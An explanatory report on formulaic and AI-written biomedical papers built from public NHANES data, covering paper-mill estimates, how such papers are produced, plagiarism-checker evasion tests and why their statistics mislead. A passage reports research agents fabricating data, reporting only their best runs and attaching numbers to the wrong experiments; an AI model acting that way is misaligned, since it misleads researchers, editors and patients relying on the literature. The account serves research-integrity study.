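# AI-Generated and Formulaic Papers in Biomedical Journals

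## What was reported in February 2026

Biomedical journals publish well over a million papers a year, and a growing number of these are mass-produced. The people behind them take a public health dataset, look for a statistical link between a trait and a disease, and write up the result in a standard form. Then they repeat the process with a different trait or disease. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do most of the writing. The studies look like ordinary research, and many have passed peer review, in which outside experts check a paper before publication.

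There is fairly direct evidence that such papers get published. Briefly's *Journals infiltrated with 'copycat' papers that can be written by AI*, a digest of a September 2025 *Nature* news story, describes a search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. The search found 411 studies, published in 112 journals between January 2021 and July 2025, that repeated earlier research using slightly different parts of the same data, such as other survey years or participants of another age or sex. ChatGPT and Gemini can also reword such a paper well enough to get it past publishers' plagiarism checks. The search looked for repetition rather than AI use, and it covers almost two years before ChatGPT was released, so 411 is not a count of AI-written papers.

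In May 2025, *Nature* published *AI linked to explosion of low-quality biomedical research papers* (Naddaf, 2025), which described an analysis by Suchak and colleagues that flagged hundreds of template-like studies, each tying a complex health condition to a single variable. Matt Spick of the University of Surrey, who worked on that analysis, described "papers that look scientific but don't hold up under scrutiny" in Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’*. The biomedical problem was therefore already known when a run of articles in early 2026 brought "AI slop" in science to general readers. Most of those articles were about fields other than biomedicine.

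### From submission to PubMed

An author submits a manuscript through a journal's website, and staff or software check it for plagiarism and missing documents. An editor then either rejects it without review, which is called a desk rejection, or sends it to a few researchers in the same field. These reviewers, who are usually unpaid, judge the methods and conclusions but seldom rerun the analysis. The editor then rejects the manuscript, asks for changes or accepts it. After publication, indexes such as PubMed list the paper, where it can be found by doctors and by researchers writing evidence syntheses, which are reviews that combine the results of many studies.

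Editors and reviewers have always relied on surface signs of competence, such as how well a paper engages with the relevant literature and methods. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist and co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, says that moderators can no longer judge papers by these signs (quoted from *Nature* in DSHR's Blog, 2026).

Many AI-generated and formulaic biomedical papers use open health datasets, which outside researchers can download or query, either freely or after an application. The one that comes up most often in this subject is NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. It combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the files.

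A researcher who finds a link in such data usually reports a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one in the data if no link really existed. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". A small p-value is only a reason to doubt that chance produced the result. The link may still come from confounding, where a third factor drives both things under study. Suppose people who take a vitamin supplement have fewer heart attacks. If they also smoke less than other people, smoking might account for the entire difference, and the p-value would still be tiny.

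Some of these studies come from researchers who need a publication. Others come from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated manuscripts and sell either the manuscripts or places on their author lists. According to the 2024 review *How to fight fake papers*, the price depends on the buyer's position in the author list and the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles.

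### What the articles covered

The first report, The Atlantic's *Science is Drowning in AI Slop*, discusses scholarly journals in general in the passages that Price (2026) reproduced on 22 January. The historian Alex Csiszar told the magazine that editors were already complaining of unmanageable piles of manuscripts in the early 19th century, and that peer review arose partly to share the load. Mandy Hill of Cambridge University Press & Assessment said that people were using LLMs to make fraudulent or shoddy work look plausible, and expected "a constant arms race".

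Around 1 February, Melissa Heikkilä reported in the Financial Times on the same worry among AI researchers. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, summarised her report on its news page in *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), which deals mainly with AI conferences. The summary mentions the life sciences once, as an area where AI companies promote their models as research partners, and nothing in it supports a claim about medical journals.

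*Nature*'s article, by Elizabeth Gibney, was about computer science. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed it on 21 February. The article opened with Raphael Wimmer of the University of Regensburg, who had used a new AI tool to write up an experiment that never took place. This took 54 seconds, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*. *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026), in American Scientist's March–April issue, begins by listing drug discovery, epidemiology and diagnostic medicine among the fields where AI is contributing to advances. Its warning about false text, figures and citations is about science in general, and its summary points include no count of biomedical papers.

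The attention is partly due to figures from AI conferences. NeurIPS, a leading conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. ICML, another leading conference, received over 24,000 for 2026, more than twice the previous year's total. The text-analysis company Pangram estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the peer reviews at a third conference, ICLR, in 2025. GPTZero, a detection firm, found more than 100 errors in 50 NeurIPS papers. Fortune (2026) reported that these included invented citations, a few with authors called "John Smith" and "Jane Doe". Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that in March ICML rejected hundreds of papers because their authors had broken its ban on using AI to review other people's submissions.

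The February claim about biomedicine came from two other sources. The more direct was a journal article dated 23 February, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026). It described a sharp increase over three years in papers that analyse open health datasets, "in many cases presenting misleading or biologically implausible findings". The article follows the 2025 NHANES analysis, which Spick also co-wrote. The other source was a piece on the technology site Techdirt, which relied on a different study, about paper mills. The 7 February edition of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* also pointed to a machine-learning model for telling paper-mill articles from genuine cancer research, and to a study of how authors who submit to BMJ journals disclose their use of AI.

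Reports about biomedical papers continued after February. In March, Barnett and Spick (2026) estimated in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* that mass-manufactured papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one for some datasets. 康 (2026) reported in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* that by September the publisher Frontiers had rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year as simple queries of public data.

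### Where "over 100,000 fake papers" comes from

In January 2026, OpenAI released Prism, a free writing workspace with the model GPT-5.2 built in. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears* warned that Prism would remove the clumsiness that gives many fake papers away. The article also repeated an estimate that over 100,000 fake biomedical papers came out in 2023, adding that AI had not generated all of them. That caveat is too weak, because the estimate does not measure AI use.

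*Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes an offer that a firm in Guangzhou made in 2022 to Bernhard Sabel, a medical psychologist in Magdeburg who edits a journal. The firm would pay him $1,000 times the journal's impact factor for each of its articles that he helped publish quickly. He played along for a while. The firm told him it had 100 full-time employees, more than 300 freelancers and over 100 manuscripts every month, and it sent him 98 of its published papers.

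Sabel and colleagues then built a test that an editor can apply without reading the science. A paper gets one point for each of four features: a private email address for the corresponding author, a hospital affiliation, a country with many paper-mill retractions, and an institution with 200 publications or fewer. It loses a point if the institution has more than 1,000 publications, and another for an unusual number of co-authors, such as more than 15. The test red-flags any paper that scores above two.

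They tried the rule on 400 known fakes, which earlier investigators had caught through retractions, copied images or false gene sequences, and on 400 presumably honest papers from 2000 and 2010. It flagged 94% of the fakes and 11.5% of the honest papers. Among 1,000 papers from 2023 it flagged 16.3%. Since some of those flags must be false alarms, they solved for the true share of fakes, p:

0.163 = 0.94p + 0.115(1 − p)

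This gives p = 0.058, or about 107,800 of the 1.86 million biomedical papers published in 2023. By the same calculation, only about a third of the flagged papers are fake.

So the number is an estimate of paper-mill fakes, inferred from who wrote a paper and where. The rule doesn't use the prose or the study design. An NHANES paper with genuine data and a worthless conclusion is not a fake in the sense of the 400 examples, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

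The estimate is also uncertain. Sampling error on 1,000 papers gives a range of roughly 57,000 to 160,000. The false-alarm rate matters even more. If the rule wrongly flags 14% of genuine 2023 papers rather than 11.5%, the estimate drops by half, and at 16.3% it drops to zero. A higher rate seems quite possible, because the genuine papers used for comparison date from years when China and India, both on the list of suspicious countries, published a smaller share of the world's research.

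The rule may raise more false alarms on today's honest papers than it did on those older ones. But Sabel and colleagues expect the true number of fakes to be higher than their estimate.

Other published figures differ partly because they count different things. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies detects paper mills, put their share of 2022 papers in biology and medicine at close to 3%, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*. On 1.86 million papers, that would be about 56,000. Roche (2023), in *The cost of fraudulent research*, repeated a 2023 preprint's figure of over 300,000 out of 1.3 million, which counted red-flagged papers with no allowance for false alarms. Sabel and Larhammar (2025), in *Reformation of science publishing*, wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of low-quality and fraudulent publications a year. Two months later, Bernard (2026),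 in *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, an editorial in the neuroscience journal *eNeuro*, wrote of hundreds of thousands of "fake publications". Bernard had signed the declaration that Sabel and Larhammar's article presents, so the two statements are hardly independent.

### Four things called slop

Much of this confusion comes from the word "slop", which covers at least four different things.

When a researcher does honest work, writes it up and has an LLM correct the English, the result is AI-polished text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, has noticed better writing in papers from China, and language tools are the likely reason. In AI-written text, the model drafts the paragraphs itself and may invent claims or references. Andrew Gray of University College London explained in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) that detection tools cannot distinguish text that AI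 wrote entirely from text that it only polished, which makes it hard for journals to filter out bad papers.

Formulaic design is a feature of the study rather than its prose. A person can write every word of a formulaic paper, and the data and arithmetic can be genuine. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which advises on how to judge medical evidence, tells reviewers to look for four signs that don't depend on who or what wrote the text: formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, no plan registered in advance, and no correction for false discoveries (significant results that arose by chance).

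Asking for the original data is still quite a good way to detect fabricated measurements. When Sabel and colleagues asked authors whether they would share their data, they got a response for one of 44 suspicious articles, compared with 46 of 48 articles in a comparison group. This test would not work for papers that use NHANES data, which are already public.

The four often occur together. Bernard describes mills that take data from public databases, run standard analyses and add introductions and discussions written by AI, and *eNeuro* has received papers that look like this. Bernard thinks such a paper isn't science even if its analysis is statistically valid, because nobody behind it was curious about anything, but concedes that there is no correct answer to what an editor should do with it. A doctor might care less about whether anyone was curious than about whether the result is true,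 which a valid calculation on real data doesn't establish.

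## How a formulaic paper is produced from public health data

Within a single year, journals published six NHANES studies of the link between "oxidative balance score" and chronic kidney disease. The score adds up parts of a person's diet and habits according to whether researchers think they promote or limit oxidative damage to cells. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found the six papers during the search that identified the 411 copycat studies described earlier. An imaginary seventh paper on the same pair can illustrate the process, because almost everything in it except the two variables could appear unchanged in a paper on another topic.

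### The data and the question

A formulaic paper starts from a dataset. The US health survey NHANES holds hundreds of variables on thousands of people, and researchers can use it without registering a plan first. It is also well respected, so a study based on it looks credible before anyone has read the methods. In cell biology, a fraudster has to invent data or alter images, and an investigator may later find the traces. Drawing on experience as a journal editor, Mainous (2025) points out in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* that an NHANES paper avoids that risk. Barnett and colleagues, in *Closing the paper mines*, describe a similar shift from fakes made one at a time to meaningless analyses of open data combined with text from an LLM.

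Getting the data was easy long before ChatGPT. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention posts the files on its website. Spick and colleagues also list an interface that lets programs request the data directly, and ready-made packages for R and Python, the two programming languages that most analysts use. But someone still had to work out which files to combine and write the code to analyse them. An LLM can now write that code for someone who couldn't. An AI agent, which is an LLM set up to carry out a series of tasks by itself, can also run the code and correct it when it fails.

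The next step is to choose a predictor and an outcome. A kidney researcher would normally begin with a question, perhaps one that came from patients or an earlier result, and then look for data that could answer it. Mainous suspects that the makers of formulaic papers instead build a matrix of variables, correlate everything with everything, keep whatever is statistically significant, and then think of a biological mechanism that could explain it. A reader sees only the finished version, in which the introduction moves from oxidative stress to the kidney as though the study had started from the biology.

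For their search, Maupin and colleagues listed 217 predictors and 162 outcomes, giving more than 35,000 possible pairs. Some terms overlap and many pairs would make little sense, but such pairs can still produce small p-values.

The simplest way to pick a pair has always been to take a published paper and swap one of its variables. An LLM can also suggest pairs, or explain a field to someone who has never worked in it. Maupin and colleagues worry about the second use even when the person means well, and call the result "epistemic trespassing." For example, a researcher who has never studied kidney disease might ask an LLM for code, find a link, and not know enough to see that it is probably meaningless or that five other groups have already reported it.

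### Years, participants and regression

The CDC releases NHANES data in cycles, usually of two years, so whoever writes a paper has to decide which cycles and which participants to include. A narrow choice can be justified, for example when the survey included a particular blood test in only a few cycles. But *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Spick and colleagues, 2025) found papers that used a limited range of years or a subset of participants without any clear justification. This suggests that whoever wrote those papers tried several selections and kept one that gave a significant result.

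A new selection of data can also turn an old paper into a "new" one. One study might use 2014–2018 and the next 2016–2020, or one might look at infertility in women aged 18 to 45 and another in women aged 20 to 45. People did this before LLMs, but each attempt took some work. An agent can try many selections unsupervised, and the finished paper would not show how many it tried. Readers can learn a lot by checking whether the methods section explains the choice of years. There should be a reason for using only three of ten available survey cycles.

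The analysis is nearly always a regression, a standard way of estimating how an outcome changes with a predictor while holding other variables constant. The 411 copycat papers most often used logistic regression, which suits outcomes that a person either has or doesn't have. Their authors typically ran it several times, adding variables each time. The first model might contain only the oxidative balance score, the second might add age and sex, and the third might add income, smoking and weight. The resulting table, with a column for each model, is one of the most recognisable parts of such a paper.

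There is nothing wrong with this kind of table, and many good epidemiologists publish them. It is suspicious, though, when the list of adjustments stays the same whatever the disease. Suchak and colleagues object to the single-factor design itself, which tests one predictor against one condition, because most of these conditions have many interacting causes.

The figures are equally standard. A paper usually includes a flowchart of how many participants were excluded, a curve of risk against the predictor, and a plot that repeats the main result for subgroups such as men, women and smokers. Once written, the code for these figures can be reused with different labels. Bernard lists publication-ready figures among the things a paper mill supplies. A person working alone can also produce them with an LLM.

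### Writing it up

Paper mills probably used to rely on sentence templates in which only the technical terms changed, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, describes how some mills employed people with PhDs to prepare the manuscripts. Plagiarism software detects template sentences because they appear in many papers. Authors who used automatic synonym tools to hide the copying produced what investigators call "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

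An LLM writes new sentences each time, so its papers need not show either trace, but they may still show a lack of thought. The cancer study describes mill papers as often generic, with sections that don't fit together and only a superficial reason for doing the research. In an NHANES paper, the introduction typically explains that the disease is a growing burden, that the predictor has something to do with inflammation or oxidative stress, and that nobody has examined the link in this population before. The last claim is easy to check by searching PubMed for the predictor and the disease. For the imaginary seventh paper, the search would bring up the other six and show that the claim is false.

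Titles also follow a pattern, roughly "Association of A with B in C: a cross-sectional study from NHANES". A cross-sectional survey measures everyone once, so it can't show which of two things came first. Spick and colleagues found that the share of NHANES paper titles containing "association" rose from 26% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. The share containing "cross-sectional" rose from 8% to 19%, and the share containing "index" from 6% to 17%. Such a title is weak evidence against any single paper, because careful researchers also write titles like this to follow reporting guidelines, which recommend stating the study design in the title or abstract.

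An ordinary chatbot is enough to write the paper, but better-suited tools keep appearing. In Prism, the writing workspace mentioned earlier, the model has access to the structure, equations and references of the paper it is editing, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism*. In April 2026 a team at Google released Paper Orchestra, which uses five specialised agents to turn a researcher's raw lab notes into a manuscript with figures and checked citations in about 40 minutes, according to The Transmitter's *The next unit of science*. The companies presumably built these tools for ordinary researchers, but the tools would work just as well on results from a blind search of NHANES.

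### Can a plagiarism checker catch a copy?

Maupin and colleagues wanted to know whether redundant papers were becoming more common, and whether an LLM could help someone produce them without being caught. They counted two papers as redundant if both analysed the same predictor and the same outcome in the same national population, even if the papers differed slightly in survey years, sex or age range. A study of a more specific group, such as cancer survivors, counted as new.

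The researchers searched PubMed and found 15,597 records. They removed comments and papers about the separate Korean survey, then matched the remaining titles against their list of predictors and outcomes, which left 3,465 papers. They then read titles and abstracts by hand, which narrowed these to 411 papers on 156 pairs of variables. Most pairs with a duplicate had only two or three papers. The 411 include the first paper on each pair, whose authors may have done nothing wrong. Without those first papers, 255 repeats remain.

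The search found 3 redundant papers from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the annual number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. Twice as many papers on the same topics should produce about four times as many duplicates by coincidence. A roughly 17-fold increase is hard to explain that way, although a fashion for certain predictors could account for part of it. The search could have missed duplicates because it relied on titles and on a list of topics that the team already associated with paper mills.

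None of this shows that anyone used an LLM. To test whether someone could have, three members of the team each took a pair with five or six existing papers and asked a different model (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o) to rewrite the published work in different wording and sentence structure. They then changed the supposed group of participants and altered the numbers to match, by hand or with the LLM, so the test manuscripts contained invented results. The researchers had to correct the models' mistakes, and each manuscript took about two hours.

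In August 2025 the three manuscripts were run through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that major publishers use. It reports how much of a text matches other documents, both in total and for each source. Excluding the reference lists, the totals were 26%, 19% and 14%. Springer Nature advises editors to pay more attention to the individual sources than to the total, and to treat matches of 1% to 5% as generally harmless. The largest single-source matches were 5%, 4% and 2%, so all three manuscripts would have passed without an automatic warning.

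This is a small test of one product, and the team does not suggest that the manuscripts would have got past a competent editor or reviewer. I still expect the basic result to hold, because this kind of checker compares words, and an LLM can keep rewording a text until the score is low enough. To find copies, an editor has to search for the idea. Even that fails when several versions arrive at different journals at about the same time, because the others are not in PubMed yet. Maupin and colleagues found such overlapping submissions to be common.

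A researcher named Degen traced a group of template studies to a company in Guangzhou that advertised tutorials for producing a publishable paper in under two hours. Such a company can sell the method and leave customers to produce the manuscripts themselves.

### The 30-minute paper

In the copycat test, people still chose the topic and fixed the errors. In a March 2026 post on the LSE Impact Blog, Barnett and Spick reported that they had recently shown how to do without this human work. They wrote that producing a plausible and entirely new paper with an AI agent had become a 30-minute task, and that no human had to think of the hypothesis or interpret the results. The post does not name the system or the dataset, and "plausible" is their own description, not a reviewer's. They criticize such work as "fast-churn research" that is not guided by a human question.

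The drop from two hours to half an hour per paper in seven months doesn't measure a gain in speed, because the first task was disguising existing papers and the second was making a new one. A better comparison may be with the firm that offered Bernhard Sabel money in 2022, which said that its 400 or so staff and freelancers produced over 100 manuscripts a month. At 30 minutes each, an agent would need about 50 hours to produce 100. The firm's staff also had to find customers and deal with journals, so a mill could not replace all of them this way, but writing would no longer limit its output.

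Other researchers are building similar systems openly. *Prompt-to-Paper* (Kamran, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) presents one for bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. One of its agents writes and runs the analysis code and inserts the numerical results into every section of the manuscript. The system then goes through repeated rounds of research and revision. Kamran and colleagues say that they want to raise the quality of AI-written papers, and that a paper should be judged by whether it fills a genuine gap in knowledge. An agent that runs a real analysis is better than one that invents numbers, but it is also what someone would need to turn NHANES data into papers without supervision.

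Agents make errors that are hard to see in the finished text. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents on an open benchmark. Unsupported numbers in the papers were usually real values from the agent's own files that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss almost all of these errors. In an NHANES paper, an agent might similarly put the correct figure for women in the row for men.

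Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues found worse behaviour in two agents for machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. According to Library Learning Space, both made up data, and both ran an experiment several times and reported only the best result. The team discovered this only after a lot of investigation. Neither study involved health surveys, but Suchak and colleagues suspect the same selective reporting in human authors who pick their survey years, and an agent can do it much faster.

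### Finding a journal

A finished manuscript usually goes to a mid-ranking journal. The author needs a journal that PubMed lists and an employer will recognise, but editors at the most selective journals would ask what the study adds. Of the 411 copycat papers, 44% appeared in five journals, and journals from the publisher Frontiers accepted 29%. On 67 occasions a journal published a pair it had already published. *Frontiers in Nutrition* accounted for 29 of these and *Scientific Reports* for 10. Large journals will have more duplicates because they publish more papers, but Maupin and colleagues also suspect that mills return to journals that have accepted their work before.

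Before LLMs, a mill could already send the same paper to several journals at once under different authors' names, although journals require authors to submit to one at a time. LLMs make this harder to detect because each journal can receive a differently worded version. Submissions of NHANES studies to Frontiers journals rose from 56 in January 2023 to 286 in November 2024, according to Mainous. Matt Spick, an associate editor at *Scientific Reports*, told The Transmitter that since at least 2024 he has received one or two nearly identical papers a day, all based on the same US health dataset.

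Most papers from mills get rejected. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors* describes how others get through. Sometimes the reviewers are not careful enough, and Mainous thinks that inexperienced ones look at the p-value and don't ask whether the proposed mechanism makes sense. Sometimes the journal lets authors suggest reviewers, and the suggested experts are members of the mill with fictitious email addresses. Brokers also arrange publication in particular journals on a large scale, as Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) showed with case studies. An LLM does not change these arrangements much, except that an author now loses very little when a paper is rejected.

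### Who wants the papers

The customers are mostly people whose careers depend on how many papers they have. Some hospitals expect doctors who seek promotion to publish, even if their job is to treat patients and they have little time or training for research. An NHANES study suits them because it requires neither a laboratory nor patients of their own. Mainous calls the peer-reviewed paper the currency of academic promotion, particularly in many low- and middle-income countries. In some countries a publication record can also help with a visa, according to Full Fact's *Paper Mills*.

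Students have similar reasons to publish. Barnett and Spick mention medical students who improve their applications with conference submissions, and institutions that require students to produce a paper to qualify. They also blame fellowships that go to the applicant with the longest CV. Universities benefit too, because league tables reward large numbers of papers and citations, and a university that is climbing the table may not check closely how its staff publish so much. Many journals charge a fee for each paper they publish, so they can also gain from papers that nobody needed.

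These pressures are much older than LLMs. *A surge of AI-driven publications* argues that generative AI amplifies them by making manuscripts quicker to produce, and that seems right. If a promotion committee counts papers, someone who spends two years on a careful study competes with people who can finish a paper in an afternoon.

People who would rather pay can buy authorship. Nick Wise, who investigates research fraud, says in Unlocking Research's *Data Diversity Podcast #3* that online advertisements for places on a paper are easy to find, at prices from $100 to over $1,000. The first and last places cost the most, because readers assume the first author did the work and the last author led it. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* adds that the price goes up once a journal has accepted the paper, presumably because the buyer no longer risks a rejection. A mill may therefore want to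 add authors late. Editors have learned to be suspicious of such requests, though a new author may have helped with the revision.

### A mill or one person with an LLM?

A paper bought from a mill and a paper someone made alone with a chatbot can look identical, because both use the same public data, the same regression and the same sort of prose. Maupin and colleagues say they cannot tell from the manuscripts alone whether the writers are well-meaning outsiders to the field or customers of a mill. Rules on redundant publication don't help much, because the copies often come from authors with no visible connection, while the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, is concerned with one group of authors submitting the same work twice.

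Despite this, the team sees "no other plausible explanation" for the overall surge than hidden common authorship, with different people buying papers from the same source. I don't think the evidence is that strong, because the tutorials Degen found suggest another explanation. If hundreds of people take the same course, or ask the same few LLMs for a promising NHANES topic, they will produce near-identical papers without paying anyone to write them. Sales of authorship are well documented, so mills must be responsible for some of the copies, but nobody can tell from the papers alone what share.

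Better evidence that a mill produced a paper usually comes from outside the paper. It might be an advertisement for places on the author list, or co-authors who have never worked together and have no obvious reason to start. A publisher can sometimes also see several versions of one manuscript under different names. In 2024 *Frontiers in Medicine* rejected 60 NHANES submissions, 46 of them in the editorial office for concerns about integrity. It rejected only 19 of those 46 solely on evidence that a mill had produced them. Mainous says the journal does not reveal which signals it uses because mills would learn to avoid them, so outsiders cannot check whether it was right about the 19.

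## Why the results of these papers are often wrong

The mistakes in a formulaic paper usually come from choices about what to test, analyse and publish, and seldom from the data or the arithmetic. The researchers test a single cause of a disease that has many, or they keep only part of the data without saying why. Often they or others have also run many tests and published only the ones that worked. These practices make a result just as unreliable when it comes from an honest doctor as when it comes from a paper mill.

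Suchak and colleagues documented all of this in a May 2025 *PLOS Biology* analysis that first drew wide attention to the template studies.

### The 341 papers

The team searched PubMed and Scopus, another large index, for papers whose titles followed the usual pattern. A title had to contain "NHANES", a form of either "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept original studies published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024 that linked a single predictor to a health condition and reported a statistically significant result. Two researchers screened the papers, and a third reviewed any they disagreed about.

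This left 341 papers in 147 journals. Journals published an average of about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. (Times Higher Education gave four as the total for 2014 to 2021, which overstates the increase.) Research on health databases was growing anyway, so the team also counted papers that mention "biobank". Those increased too, but far too little to explain the rise in NHANES papers. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a main author who worked in China, compared with 292 of the 316 papers after that.

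Frontiers published 22% of the papers, BioMed Central 18% and Springer 13%. BioMed Central and Springer both belong to Springer Nature, which therefore published nearly a third. The journals had an average impact factor of 3.6.

Suchak and colleagues deliberately kept their search narrow, and they suspect that the true number of such papers could be in the thousands. They do not claim that any individual paper came from a paper mill, and they say that many of the reported links are still of interest. Because the team selected the 341 papers for their formulaic titles and significant results, nobody can use the sample to estimate what share of all NHANES research is unsound.

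### One predictor at a time

The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 health conditions. Depression was the subject of 28 papers, which linked it to blood cadmium, vitamin C, muscle mass, overactive bladder, cholesterol, pesticides and bad teeth, among other things. Of those 28 papers, 24 were from 2023 or 2024.

Many such traits are correlated, which makes confounding likely. Poverty, for example, might explain a link between bad teeth and depression. Authors usually adjust for age, sex, smoking and education. This helps, but it only accounts for the variables in the model.

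Adjusting for other factors can reverse a result. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* (Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai, 2026) tested 619 exposures, such as nutrients and pollutants, against 305 measured traits in NHANES. Among the links that passed a very strict test of significance, 932 changed direction after adjustment for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity and survey year. For example, people with more cadmium in their blood tended to have a higher body mass index before adjustment but a lower one afterwards. These were only the standard adjustments, and a factor that nobody measured could reverse a result again.

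The links were also very weak. A single exposure typically explained an extra 0.14% of the variation in a trait. In a survey of thousands of people, a link can be this weak and still have a tiny p-value. Models with 20 exposures explained more, with a median of 3.5%. This supports Suchak and colleagues' view that researchers should study the causes of a disease together.

Researchers can also link a single predictor to too many diseases. The team found 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts. Their authors linked the index to kidney stones, hearing loss, asthma, stroke and obesity, among other conditions. Inflammation increases in many illnesses, so a doctor can learn little about any one of them from a raised index.

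Because the survey is cross-sectional, the same variable can also be a predictor in one paper and an outcome in another. In one of the 341 papers, C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was a predictor of gum disease. In another, it was the outcome and healthy behaviour was the predictor. An author can therefore get a second paper from the same pair of variables by swapping them.

### How many links chance produces

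A blind search of NHANES can produce a great many false discoveries. The latest survey has over 700 variables. Imagine exactly 700 that have nothing to do with one another. The number of pairs is

700 × 699 / 2 = 244,650

Each unrelated pair has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so somebody who tested them all would expect about 12,200 false positives, each of which could become a paper. Software can now run and write up such tests with little human help.

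This shows why a p-value of 0.04 from a search like this is such weak evidence. It doesn't estimate how many false papers exist, because real NHANES variables are often related and many pairs would make no sense to any editor.

The usual remedy is a multiple-testing correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many hypotheses. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 244,650 tests the threshold would be about 0.0000002. This makes even one false result unlikely, but it also throws away many real ones. Other methods tolerate some false discoveries and try to limit their share, often to 5%. Suchak and colleagues used one of these, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, because it remains valid when the variables are correlated. It replaces each p-value with a larger one:

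adjusted p = p × m × c(m) / rank

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m

Here m is the number of tests, and rank is the result's position when the p-values are sorted from smallest to largest. If a result has a larger adjusted value than one lower down the list, it takes the smaller value.

The team applied this correction to the 28 depression papers. With m = 28, c(m) is about 3.93. The weakest result, for blood pressure, had p = 0.044 and rank 28, so its adjusted value is 0.044 × 28 × 3.93 / 28 = 0.173, well above 0.05. Inflammatory bowel disease had p = 0.002 and rank 13, which gives an adjusted value of 0.017. It is the last result to pass, so only 13 of the 28 findings remain significant.

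| Predictor of depression | Reported p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity (2022 paper) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Muscle mass | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Physical activity (2024 paper) | 0.032 | 0.153 |
| Serum vitamin D | 0.032 | 0.153 |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 0.173 |

None of the 28 papers corrected for multiple testing. A large part of the problem is that an author who reports a single test has nothing to correct for. If one team had tested all 28 predictors and reported them together, a competent reviewer would have asked for a correction.

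Chance can't be the whole explanation, though. Twelve of the 28 papers had p-values below 0.001. If all 28 had been chance results under 0.05, only about one in 50 should have been that small, or roughly half a paper. Something besides chance produced most of those twelve. It may be a real effect, confounding, or depression being the cause instead of the result. Poor dental health passes the correction easily, but the correction only deals with chance, and people who are depressed may well stop looking after their teeth.

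### Choosing which years to use

An author can also run many tests but report only one. NHANES completed ten two-year surveys between 1999 and 2018, which gives 55 ways to choose a single survey or several consecutive ones. Excluding groups such as men or people over 60 adds more possible tests.

Suchak and colleagues compared the years of data used in each of the 14 papers on the inflammation index with the years available when it came out. By their count, ten of the 14 left out some of the available years. Two papers on diabetes used 2003–2018 and 2017–2020, although the data went back to 1999. A paper on obesity used 2011–2018, although NHANES has weighed people throughout. Some of the ten left out only the end of the series, which seems much less suspicious because the pandemic interrupted the 2019–2020 survey and made its data awkward to use. Across all 341 papers, the median was four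 years of data, or two surveys.

If two variables are unrelated and an author tests them separately in each of ten surveys, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Patel and colleagues found a lower rate in practice. Of the 1,211 pairs they could test in all ten surveys, 11% were significant in exactly one. For each of these roughly 130 pairs, an author could report the one significant result and not mention the other nine surveys.

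A finished paper seldom reveals whether its hypothesis was chosen to fit the results, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). The UK Biobank, a British health database, offers some indirect evidence, because researchers have to state their question when they apply for the data. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) compared 321 published papers with the questions listed on the Biobank's website. A quarter of the papers had moved a long way from the stated question, and the share rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025.

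The figures cover topics that were already associated with formulaic research, so they don't apply to UK Biobank studies in general. The Biobank also sometimes approves a change of research question without announcing it, so some of these authors probably had permission to change theirs.

### Vitamin D and depression

The vitamin D paper in the table, *Negative Association between Serum Vitamin D Levels and Depression* (Ma and Li, 2023), shows how such a result comes about. It compared vitamin D in the blood with answers to a depression questionnaire in 7,562 adults from the 2007–2018 surveys. Before adjustment, people with more vitamin D had slightly lower odds of depression (p < 0.0001). The link remained after adjustment for age, sex and race, but was no longer statistically significant after further adjustment for income, weight, diet, exercise and other factors (p = 0.41).

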